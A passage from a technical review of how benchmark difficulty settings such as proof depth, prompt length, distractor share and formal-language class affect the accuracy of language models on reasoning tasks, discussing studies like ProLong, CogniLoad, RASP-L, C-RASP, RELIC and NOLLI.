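All eight models did well on shallow problems, and most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best but still fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it through depth 12 and then dropped sharply. An ordinary Prolog interpreter takes about half a second on the largest programs.

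In ProLong, the depth label understates the work a proof requires. Most rules have several conditions, so a proof branches like a tree, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the proofs as simple chains. Depth measures only the longest branch. The median program has 95 rules at depth 10, 666 at depth 16 and about 2,400 at depth 22, and a full proof has to use all of them. Two more levels can double the number of steps. A ProLong proof of depth 20 is therefore a far longer task than a problem by Juran and colleagues with 20 mandatory steps.

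When models failed, they mostly answered that the query was unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, claiming that the program failed conditions it satisfied. It correctly rejected 91 unprovable queries, but identified the missing fact in its reasoning for only 11% of them. GPT-5.5 identified it in 34 of its 84 correct rejections, judging by OpenAI's summaries of its reasoning. If the test had included only unprovable queries, these models would have appeared to cope well with depth. The Qwen3.5 models instead often reached their token limit before answering, even at depth 10.

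Depth and text length rise together in ProLong (correlation 0.97), with the median program growing from 133 tokens to 62,000. To separate their effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at different depths within each, so that the text was equally long for shallow and deep queries. The average accuracy of four open models fell from 99.1% at depth 0 to 69.8% at depth 10 on the original test, and from 85.5% to 68.3% with text length fixed. Depth by itself therefore lowered accuracy by about 17 points over ten levels. Text length mattered nearly as much. At depth 0, where the model only has to check whether the program states a fact, accuracy was about 14 points lower with the longer text.

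### Chains of implications and arithmetic

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), Liu, Dhole and colleagues tested three small Qwen models on problems from GraphLI, a generator that composes proofs from standard rules of propositional logic and words them as statements about student life. They varied proof depth from 2 to 10 and, independently, the number of distractors (irrelevant implications) from 0 to 10. In half the problems, the conclusion followed from the premises. For the other half, they removed or altered a premise, or altered the conclusion, and checked that the conclusion no longer followed.

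In GraphLI, accuracy fell steadily with depth and was close to guessing by depth 8, while irrelevant implications had a weaker effect. The smallest model scored below 50% because it often gave its answer in the wrong format. The depth is planted, so the curves don't show how many steps the problems required.

Primary-school arithmetic word problems give a similar result. Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *DEDUCE*, changed the numbers in known problems, supplied the first few steps of a correct solution and checked the values a model calculated from there. Accuracy fell by 15% to 30% as the checked value moved from one step to five steps beyond those supplied, but stayed fairly steady as the number of supplied steps grew. Some chains of family relations, however, get harder as they get shorter.

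Even where depth ranks problems well, training can greatly change the depth at which a model fails. Liu and colleagues then trained the same three Qwen models on GraphLI. Before training, all three scored 50% or less on problems of depth 15. After training on depths 2 to 5 and then on depth 15, they scored 87% to 91%.

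## Long contexts: text length and irrelevant statements

ProLong's prompts grew longer as its proofs grew deeper, so separating the effects of length and depth required a second experiment. The same problem arises whenever a tester lengthens a prompt. The extra text may contain facts needed for the answer, distractors, or just more words, and it may also change where the needed facts appear.

### Four changes to one puzzle

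Suppose that Ana wears a red hat and Ben a blue one, and that four statements then apply in order:

1. Whoever wears red changes to green.
2. Whoever wears blue changes to white.
3. Whoever wears green changes to yellow.
4. Whoever wears white changes to black.

The question is what colour Ana's hat is at the end. It goes from red to green to yellow, so statements 1 and 3 are relevant and the other two are distractors. A tester can change four things about this prompt almost independently:

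- To change only the number of tokens, make the statements wordier ("Anyone who is wearing a red hat at this point takes it off and puts on a green one").
- To change only the number of relevant facts, add "Whoever wears yellow changes to pink" and "Whoever wears black changes to grey", and shorten the wording to keep the token count the same. Half the statements are still distractors.
- To change only the share of distractors, delete statement 4 and make the others wordier to compensate. One statement in three is now a distractor, instead of one in two.
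- To change only the position of the relevant facts, use the order 1, 3, 2, 4 or 2, 4, 1, 3. Ana's hat still ends up yellow.

If the total number of statements is fixed, however, the number of relevant statements and their share can only change together.

### CogniLoad's three settings

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) built larger puzzles of this kind in *CogniLoad*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In one example, Brent starts with green socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music. In the first statement, everyone wearing green socks listens to electronic music. In the second, everyone who is wearing purple gloves and last listened to classical music puts on yellow gloves. This no longer applies to Brent, because he has now listened to electronic music. After all the statements, the model has to give the colour of Brent's socks.

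The generator has three settings. Intrinsic difficulty, d, controls the number of people, attributes and possible values, and the number of conditions and changes a statement can have. With d = 3, there are three people with three attributes each, and each attribute has four possible values. The other settings are the number of statements, N, and the share of statements that change the person in the question, ρ. Kaiser and colleagues used five values of d from 1 to 10, four of N from 20 to 250, and seven of ρ from 5% to 95%, which makes 140 combinations. They tested 22 reasoning models on 100 puzzles per combination, except for DeepSeek-R1 and the Google and OpenAI models, which they tested on 10.

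Most models became less accurate as d rose, and 12 of the 22 were below 50% by d = 5. The number of statements had a stronger effect than d. The table gives accuracy averaged over the other two settings, and the number of statements at which a regression predicts 50% accuracy.

| Model | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 250 | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 76% | 383 |
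| o3 | 99% | 98% | 94% | 68% | 357 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 82% | 21% | 153 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 87% | 56% | 27% | 105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 55% | 38% | 26% | 54 |

Kaiser and colleagues fitted the regression separately for each model. If p is the chance of a correct answer, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d + β₂ log₁₀N + β₃ρ + β₄ρ².

The left side is 0 when p is 50%. Setting two of the parameters to their averages and solving for the third gives its threshold. For Qwen3-32B, β₂ is −2.75, so doubling the number of statements from the threshold of 54 lowers predicted accuracy from 50% to 30%.

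The highest thresholds are extrapolations, since no puzzle had more than 250 statements. The highest thresholds for d, 14.8 for GPT-5 and 19.1 for o3, are even less reliable. Each puzzle uses d attributes and the generator has only 12, so it can't make puzzles at either level. o3's threshold is higher because its fitted curve falls more gently, although it did no better than GPT-5 at any tested value of d.

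For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the thresholds mostly measure how much it wrote. The prompt and answer together were limited to 32,000 tokens, and 317 of its 349 failures came from reaching that limit. On the longest puzzles, 82 of its 350 attempts stayed within the limit, and 72 of those were correct.

### The U-shaped effect of distractors

Many models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant. As the share rose, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97% to 89% and then recovered to 91%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ended up more accurate than it started (from 38% to 53%), while Phi-4-reasoning-plus ended up less accurate (from 59% to 45%). The mid-range dip was deeper in puzzles with a higher d. It mostly disappeared at 250 statements, where many models did badly at every share.

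The regression supports a curved relationship, since the ρ² term is statistically significant for 18 of the 22 models. The location of the low point is less clear, because the coefficients put it anywhere between 38% and 65% for those 18 models, and above 50% for ten of them. A U shape also makes a single threshold for ρ misleading. Qwen3-32B's threshold is 94%, but its fitted curve is also above 50% when fewer than about 23% of the statements are relevant.

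Kaiser and colleagues attribute the U shape to two competing effects. Paper Notes' *CogniLoad*, a summary of the conference version, describes them as fewer distractors to filter out and more changes to track as ρ rises. Both are plausible, but the U shape does not establish them. At 100 statements, raising ρ from 25% to 50% adds 25 relevant statements and removes 25 distractors, so the change in accuracy doesn't separate their effects.

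Two opposing effects also don't necessarily produce a U. Suppose that a model slips on each relevant statement with probability s and on each distractor with probability t, independently. Its accuracy is then

(1 − s)^(ρN) × (1 − t)^((1 − ρ)N).

The logarithm of this is linear in ρ, so accuracy either rises steadily or falls steadily as ρ increases. A U-shaped curve requires another effect. For example, each additional statement of one kind might do less harm than the one before, or a mixture might be hard in itself because the model can't assume either that most statements apply or that most don't.

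A better test of the effect of adding distractors would compare existing puzzles with the same number of relevant statements. Puzzles with N = 50 and ρ = 50%, N = 100 and ρ = 25%, and N = 250 and ρ = 10% all have 25 relevant statements, with 25, 75 and 225 distractors respectively, although the text also gets longer. Similarly, puzzles of the same three lengths with ρ = 50%, 75% and 90% all have 25 distractors, while the number of relevant statements rises from 25 to 75 to 225.

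A high share of relevant statements also makes a shortcut possible. A model that ignored all the conditions and reported the last sock colour assigned by any statement would be right about 95% of the time at ρ = 95%, but only about half the time at ρ = 50%. Most models scored far below 95% even with few distractors, so they can't have used this rule consistently. But the shortcut shows that a solver needs fewer statements than the number counted as relevant, much as a proof can require fewer steps than its planted depth.

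Kaiser and colleagues also report that difficulty and length interact. For 17 of the 22 models, raising both together hurt performance more than their separate effects predicted. They found no such interaction for GPT-5 and o3, but those two were tested on a tenth as many puzzles as most of the open models, so a modest interaction would have been harder to detect.

### Longer tasks that need no new idea

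The word-counting tests by Malek and colleagues show that the effect of text length can depend on how much a model has to do with the text. When GPT-4o had one word to count, raising the minimum paragraph length from 50 to 150 left its score at 100%. With six words, the same change cut its score from 75% to 30%. The extra text adds work because the model has more words to check against the list.

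Malek and colleagues lengthened other tasks similarly. In their travel-planning problems, models made more mistakes when the route had to include more cities. In arithmetic word problems about people who own and exchange things, the researchers added sentences about other people, such as a statement that someone is generous and enjoys sharing food. Models sometimes overlooked a necessary statement among the irrelevant ones. The researchers caution that text length and the amount of computation usually rise together when a tester increases such settings.

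### Padding a problem without changing it

Putting irrelevant text before a complete problem avoids that difficulty. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, once with each problem alone and once with it placed after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, padded | Thinking tokens, alone | Thinking tokens, padded |
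|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models were less accurate with the padding, though Gemini's loss of 2.5 points could be due to chance. They also wrote 14% to 51% less. When Gemma and gpt-oss-120b were run 50 times on each of 30 problems, padding mainly reduced accuracy on those that were already of medium or high difficulty.

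The models mainly seem to have checked their work less. On a different set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner with padding, but its reasoning after that point shrank by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of padding in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no padding and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding. Since the earlier reasoning was identical, the padding must have made the model stop sooner. The same problem can take half as many thinking tokens when irrelevant text comes first, which is another reason not to treat thinking tokens as a measure of difficulty.

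*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) makes the broader claim that input length is harmful in itself. In tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance still fell when the padding was whitespace, and when the researchers masked the padding, which blocked the model from attending to it but left the relevant text in its original position.

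Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that masking and whitespace are poor controls. In Liu's main test, a model had to find one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and repeat the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the statement, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B did as well as it did with no padding. Masking that text lowered its score by 46 percentage points. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that masking leaves in the numbering of positions, since such gaps never occur in training.

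The same model also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with inputs of 4,096 tokens. It scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace, so the supposedly harmless whitespace lowered the score most. Liu's results weaken the case that length alone explains the earlier losses, but they don't show that ordinary padding is always harmless. The main test required no reasoning, and the Shakespeare extract was ordinary text that the models could see.

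### Retrieval tests and rival statements

Earlier work on long inputs focused on retrieval. RULER (2024) hid facts in irrelevant text of adjustable length and also included tasks such as counting frequent words. According to *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026), RULER showed that most models could handle no more than half the length their developers claimed. NoLiMa (2025) made retrieval harder by minimizing the words that the hidden fact shared with the question. Other early experiments found that models had trouble using facts in the middle of a long text.

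Finding a single fact in neutral text is now easy even for very small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96% to 100% in Liu's test at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes many long-context tests as saturated or not robust, so they no longer separate strong models well.

The content of the surrounding text can matter much more than its length. When Liu replaced the neutral text with other statements about secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But some of those statements (about 50 on average at 32,000 tokens) gave the river a different code, so the question no longer had a single right answer. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% when no statement contradicted the right one, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Codes for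 other things did little harm at those lengths. Their effect in longer prompts remains unmeasured, because all of Liu's longer prompts with added code statements contained contradictions.

Liu explains the losses through attention. Each earlier token gets a score, and the weight on the right statement is

e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)),

where s* is its score and the sum runs over everything else in the text. If the right statement contributes 1,000 to this calculation, a thousand dull tokens that contribute 0.1 each leave it with 91% of the weight. Three near-copies that contribute 1,000 each leave it with 25%. In 126,473 trials, the measured weight accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how unlikely a model found the right code, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of text length. Liu did not change the weights directly, so this shows that attention predicts failure but not that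 it causes it.

A Korean spelling test supports the same conclusion. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) found that scores dropped as the number of answer options rose to 100. To check whether longer prompts caused the drop, the researchers padded prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, at least as long as those with many options. They attribute most of the drop to the number of similar options, although English padding badly affected some models.

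### More reasoning in the same amount of text

The reverse of padding is to add reasoning while holding length fixed. Al-Negheimish and colleagues show why an experiment is better here than a statistical correction. Length and depth rose together in the original ProLong problems, and a regression attributed nearly all the decline in performance to text length (coefficient −1.48) and almost none to proof depth (−0.15). In their second experiment, the coefficients were −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth.

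Coding agents show a similar effect of depth. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), agents repair web applications, and deeper tasks require more repairs that depend on one another. Scores kept falling beyond depth 4, although prompts grew little. Scores also fell with depth among runs with similar prompt lengths. This evidence is weaker than the ProLong experiment because it compares completed runs, in which the agent's own actions affect the prompt length.

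The wording of a question can also make a task require more work without lengthening the text. Jain and Velingker gave models lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for a run of consecutive words that contained certain strings. Each list had only one such run, but most models were less accurate when asked for every run than when asked for any one. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and did much better.

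They tested the effect of position in a related task, finding five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The lists contained eight decoys, each with one pair of words swapped. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the decoys were scattered through the lists or clustered near the right answer, even though their number stayed the same.

Qin and colleagues looked for such effects in 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question, they measured how much of the text was evidence for the answer, how far apart the pieces of evidence were, and how many dependent steps led from the evidence to the answer. They then tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models.

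Within each source of questions, and with the other properties held fixed, scores were lower on questions three quarters of the way up a property's range than on those a quarter of the way up. The difference was 1.7 percentage points for text length, 2.1 for the amount of evidence, 1.1 for its spread and 1.6 for the number of steps. The evidence typically made up less than 1% of the text, so the lower scores with more evidence are consistent with the falling left side of CogniLoad's U. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, though, more evidence went with higher scores.

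The same increase in length went with a loss of 2.0 points when the evidence was spread out and 1.1 points when it was close together. Qin and colleagues call the first a sharp decline and the second relatively stable, which is strong wording for a difference of 0.9 points. The two language models that counted reasoning steps agreed on only 66% of the questions, and this noise may have made the estimated effect of reasoning steps too small.

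## Formal languages: input length and computational class

A longer prompt usually also gives a model more work to do, so the effects of length and workload are hard to separate. Formal languages allow a cleaner comparison because two tasks can use the same string and differ only in what the model has to decide about it.

A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule. Four come up constantly in this research. Parity contains the strings of 0s and 1s that have an even number of 1s. Majority contains those with more 1s than 0s. The copy language contains strings whose second half repeats the first, such as 011011. The language of balanced brackets contains (()()) but not )( because the closing bracket comes before the opening one. A generator for any of these needs little more than a length setting and a random-number routine.

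Researchers often train a small model on short strings and test it on longer ones. This measures length generalization, the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any in training. T5-small partly showed this ability when it solved Blocks World puzzles larger than those it had trained on.

### Parity and majority on the same string

The string 1101001 has four 1s and three 0s, so parity and majority both accept it. Misreading any one digit reverses the parity answer, but it changes the majority answer only if the other digits are evenly split. In a random string, the chance of an even split falls from 31% at 7 digits to 8% at 101 and 2.5% at 1,001.

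The way language models compute widens this gap. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that process tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions. With equal weights, that average is the share of 1s in the string, and majority only requires checking whether it exceeds one half. Getting parity from the average requires the exact count. In a string of 1,000 digits, 500 ones and 501 ones give shares of 50.0% and 50.1% but need opposite answers. A model could instead flip a running result at every 1, but that takes one sequential step per 1, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the string.

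### The Chomsky hierarchy and a test of 20,910 networks

The Chomsky hierarchy, an older classification that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, puts parity among the easiest languages. It sorts languages by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. A regular language needs only a fixed number of internal states, and parity needs two, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. A context-free language may also need a stack, a memory where only the top item is accessible. Majority and balanced brackets are context-free, and they need the stack to keep a count that can grow without limit. A context-sensitive language, such as copying, may need a tape that is as long as the input and that the machine can read and write anywhere. The languages at the top of the hierarchy need a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape.

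*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this order predicts length generalization. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the average share of output symbols that the best network of each type got right. Guessing scores 50%, or 20% on sorting. Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and update an internal state.

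| Task | Class | Recurrent | Recurrent with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the first and last symbols match? | regular | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Parity | regular | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Reverse a string | context-free | 62.0% | 100% | 62.3% |
| Duplicate a string | context-sensitive | 50.3% | 100% | 52.8% |
| Sort symbols | context-sensitive | 27.9% | 70.7% | 91.9% |

The Chomsky hierarchy predicted fairly well which tasks recurrent networks could handle. Plain ones handled regular tasks, and adding a stack or a tape generally let them handle the classes that need one. Transformers did not fit the order, since they failed on parity but passed on sorting, which is in a higher class. As with solver conflicts in satisfiability, a measure designed for one kind of machine did not predict difficulty for another.

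Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers did worse on longer strings because positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position, take unfamiliar values there. Their transformers also had to produce the whole output in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps, so the results are little evidence of what a reasoning model can do.

### RASP-L: programs without loops

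*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure of difficulty designed for transformers. The measure builds on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer can do. Each line of a RASP program either applies the same operation at every position or, like attention, selects earlier positions that meet a condition and combines their values. Programs cannot contain loops or branches.

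The restricted version, RASP-L, allows only small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or move one step forward or back, but it may not do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Under the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer will probably generalize to inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training examples.

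Zhou and colleagues could write such programs for counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalized on all four. On counting, models trained on sequences with a maximum length of 60 or more were nearly perfect at length 150. The researchers found no simple program for parity, ordinary addition or copying with repeated symbols, and transformers failed on all three. On parity and addition, accuracy was at chance on inputs only five tokens longer than the training examples.

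The two copying tasks involve the same operation on strings of the same length, so they show how much a setting other than length can matter. If no symbol repeats, the model can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and write the next one. In a string made of only two symbols, each occurs many times, so this lookup is ambiguous and the model has to track exact positions.

RASP-L was too loosely defined to prove that no program exists, and failing to find one is weaker evidence than a proof. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also objects that a large transformer starts training with a chaotic mixture of many computations, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists.

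### C-RASP: programs that count

A year later, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave a more formal version in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their framework extends C-RASP, a language whose programs can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) explains that C-RASP can express everything a transformer with finite numerical precision can, but not everything a transformer with unlimited precision can.

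The program for majority counts the 1s and the 0s and compares the totals. For balanced brackets, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones at each position, counts the positions where the difference is negative, and accepts if that count and the final difference are both zero. No program exists for parity, because comparisons can show which of two counts is larger, but the parity answer alternates with every additional 1.

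| Language | Chomsky class | C-RASP program |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | regular | no |
| The last symbol other than e is b | regular | no |
| Even-length strings of a single symbol | regular | yes, with position information |
| Majority | context-free | yes |
| Balanced brackets | context-free | yes |
| Some a's, as many b's, as many c's | context-sensitive | yes |
| Copying | context-sensitive | no |

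In the proof for copying, two people each hold half of a string, with N symbols per half. If a task meets the conditions of the theory, a message of C × log₂N bits about the first half, for some fixed C, is enough to complete the transformer's computation on the second. That allows Nᶜ messages, but if the alphabet has two symbols, there are 2ᴺ possible first halves. With C = 10 and N = 100, there are 10²⁰ messages for about 10³⁰ first halves. Many first halves must therefore share a message, which doesn't contain enough information to determine which of them the second half should match. This argument doesn't rule out parity, for which one bit would be enough, so parity required a separate proof.

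Huang and colleagues also proved a guarantee for an idealized learner. The learner is given the right answer for every input up to length n/2 and picks nearly the simplest transformer that fits them all, by a specified measure of simplicity. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the chosen transformer is correct up to length n once n is large enough. Real training uses only a sample of strings and doesn't search for the simplest solution, so experiments have to show whether the guarantee is useful.

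In their experiments, transformers trained on lengths up to 50 and tested on lengths from 101 to 150 succeeded on the 13 of 17 regular languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. Results on eight algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, then found a procedure that determines whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. They trained transformers without position information on 125 languages, again up to length 50. On languages with a program, accuracy stayed nearly perfect in tests of up to 500 symbols. On the others, accuracy collapsed soon after length 50. This is strong support, but the results show the best case. For each language, they chose the model settings that did best on the longest test strings and plotted the best of several training runs,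 so a typical run could do worse.

The procedure separates languages that look almost identical. One consists of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, the other of ab and aabb, and only the language with bbaa has a C-RASP program. If a is a step up and b is a step down, the height in that language is −1 after both b and bba, but a different symbol has to come next. Counting distinguishes the two cases, because after b there has been one more step from 0 to −1 than from −1 to −2, while after bba the two counts are equal. In the language with aabb, the height is 1 after both a and aab, and comparing such counts gives the same result in both cases, so the model has to determine which of the two happened most recently. The previous symbol would be enough to determine this, but without position information these models could not reliably find that symbol.

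None of this establishes how long the training strings need to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points out that a computable limit would be useful because a learner could check every string up to that length and stop. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no such limit is computable for C-RASP in general, and the limit for a finite-precision version is exponential. In practice, transformers often generalize quickly, so these worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary training. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives conditions under which a few long training strings can work better than many short ones, so the mix of lengths matters too.

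### Written steps

Everything so far concerns a transformer that answers in one pass. When it writes intermediate steps, it runs all its layers again for every new token and can read what it has already written, so the number of sequential computations can grow with the size of the problem.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a C-RASP program for parity that works this way. The model alternates between writing "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd". Each step only requires comparing two counts and checking the previous word, so the program turns parity into a series of tasks much like majority.

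The relevant length is now the number of steps. A string of 1,000 digits needs four words if it contains three 1s and 501 words if it contains 500. A generator that controls only the number of digits doesn't control the number of steps. For random strings, the number of steps is usually close to half the number of digits, so digit count would still rank the difficulty levels well. But a generator that produced strings with few 1s could make long inputs easier than short ones.

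Zhou and colleagues had already shown that written steps could help with parity. They put a distinct label before each digit and trained transformers to copy the label of every 1, followed by the running parity. All models trained on inputs of up to 40 digits had perfect accuracy on inputs of 50. Written steps reduced accuracy on another task, finding the most common symbol, which is easy for a transformer in one pass. This happened when the model had to write out steps that needed a longer RASP-L program than the answer did.

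In principle, a transformer that writes out enough steps can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Earlier work used this to explain why writing out steps helps. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits with majority gates. Parity is in TC⁰, which shows that being able to represent a solution doesn't guarantee learning one that works on longer inputs. Tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements is probably outside TC⁰.

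Kraus and colleagues correct this account by proving that if the vocabulary is fixed and the written steps follow a C-RASP program, the answers remain within TC⁰. Weights that solve harder problems may exist, but the theory gives no reason to expect that a model trained on short examples will find weights that work on long ones.

They also show a way around the limit. Each memory location gets its own label, so the supply of labels grows with the problem, and the model records changes instead of values. Suppose x starts at 0 and then becomes 1, 0 and 1. With a log of values, the model has to find the latest entry, and C-RASP cannot handle that kind of recency question. With a log of changes, it can count two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, and conclude that x is 1. This format lets the idealized learner extend any Turing machine computation to longer inputs. In experiments, transformers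 trained from scratch did not extend written reasoning on parity, logical formulas or rearrangements to longer inputs, but labels and change logs helped. The same ideas improved the answers of three existing open language models.

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives a model extra computation steps without having it write out intermediate steps. It runs the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for larger problems. This produced better length generalization than the other methods tested. The paper's example programs cover copying, parity and addition.

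### RELIC: grammars in the prompt

In all these experiments the model learned one language from examples. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) instead gave general-purpose language models an unfamiliar grammar in the prompt and asked whether that grammar could produce a given string. In one small example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become the words t43, t51, t66 and t72, respectively. This grammar produces only "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the answer for "t51 t43 t66 t72" is no.

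The benchmark has 200 random context-free grammars, with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two, and strings of 1 to 50 words. A standard method considers every stretch of the string and every way to split it in two. For a string of ℓ words, the number of splits is

(ℓ³ − ℓ) / 6,

or 165 for 10 words and 20,825 for 50. With 500 rules to try at each split, the longest strings could take about ten million checks. Petty and colleagues calculate that a transformer solving every case would need a number of written steps that grows in proportion to the number of rules and at least as fast as ℓ^1.7.

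They tested eight models from spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4% accuracy when yes and no cases counted equally, followed by GPT-4.1 mini with 63.4% and o4-mini with 59.2%. Random guessing would score 50%. Newer models may well do much better, so the pattern of results is more informative than the scores.

Accuracy fell as grammars grew larger. In a regression, a tenfold increase in two-symbol rules lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points for o3 and 14 for o4-mini, at average string length. All models were at or below chance as the number of rules approached 500.

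The effect of string length is less certain. Petty and colleagues report that accuracy over both kinds of case fell with length for every model, most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 words. But in their regression, longer strings were associated with higher accuracy for five of the eight models at average grammar size. The models' tendency to favor one answer, which also distorted the satisfiability results, probably contributes to this. GPT-4.1 answered no to most strings at every length, while GPT-4.1 nano answered yes to nearly all strings of 50 words.

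The theory requires models to write more as strings get longer, but their token use peaked at strings of 4 to 12 words, depending on the model, and then fell. Even the peak was far below the token limits. A GPT-5 judge classified the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models and found that they moved from applying the rules to guessing at around the same lengths. The judge agreed with human annotators on 83% of 62 responses. Petty and colleagues infer that o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, must also have moved to guessing. The two models' falling accuracy makes this plausible, but a short response does not prove that a model guessed, because some strings can be rejected quickly.

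### The strings a generator actually draws

A computational class describes how a rule behaves over strings of every length. Any test has a maximum string length, so its strings form a finite set, which is always regular, whatever rule produced it. A rule's class can therefore indicate how the work grows with length in the worst case, but not how hard a particular string of 50 symbols is.

In RELIC, for example, checking every split ensures the right answer for all strings, but some strings take far less work. The string "t51 t43 t66 t72" can be rejected from its first word, because everything the small grammar produces starts with t43. The benchmark's negative examples are random strings of words, which Petty and colleagues describe as the easier kind. Their code can also create negative examples by making small edits to valid strings, but they did not use those in the reported tests. One-word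 strings need no search, because the starting symbol always becomes at least two words. Accuracy varied substantially even among grammars of similar size, and the same grammars were hard for most models. Neither the class nor the number of rules can explain that variation.

Random sampling can also make a task nearly trivial. Only 16,796 of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 brackets are balanced, so always answering no would be right 98.4% of the time. In the majority task, the hardest strings are those where the counts of 1s and 0s differ by one. At 1,001 digits, only 5% of random strings are that close, and the average difference is about 25. A model that slightly misjudges the share of 1s would still answer most of the test correctly.

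Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in addition, where random sums rarely carry through many columns in a row. With labels on the digits, transformers generalized to longer random sums whether they wrote the units digit or the leading digit first. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 at three digits, most models that wrote the units digit first were perfect once they had trained on more than 40 digits. Models that wrote the leading digit first showed no length generalization on these sums. They did generalize to them when the researchers changed the training generator to pick the length of the carry chain first and then a matching sum.

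## Setting difficulty levels by measured accuracy

In the cases so far, designers chose a generator's settings first and measured accuracy afterwards. They can instead choose a target accuracy for each level and adjust the settings until one chosen model, the reference model, reaches it. The levels will then differ in difficulty for that model, but they may not differ for other models, and they may not help explain why a problem is hard.

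### The tuning loop in NOLLI

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, August 2026) uses this method for 15 types of puzzle, including Sudoku, Minesweeper, ciphers and questions about Korean kinship terms. Ten types are in both English and Korean and five are only in Korean, which makes 25 tasks. Each task has 100 instances at each of three levels, for 7,500 in all. The target accuracies for the reference model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash at medium reasoning effort, are 75% on Easy, 50% on Medium and 25% on Hard, each within 10 percentage points.

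For each task, the group picked settings that seemed likely to matter, ran Gemini on 100 instances per level, and changed the settings until all three levels were within range and at least 10 points apart. All 51 levels tuned this way ended up within range because the tuning continued until they did. The other 24 levels are a better test because they apply settings tuned on the English puzzles to the Korean versions. Of these, 21 were within range and the other three missed by 2 to 7 points.

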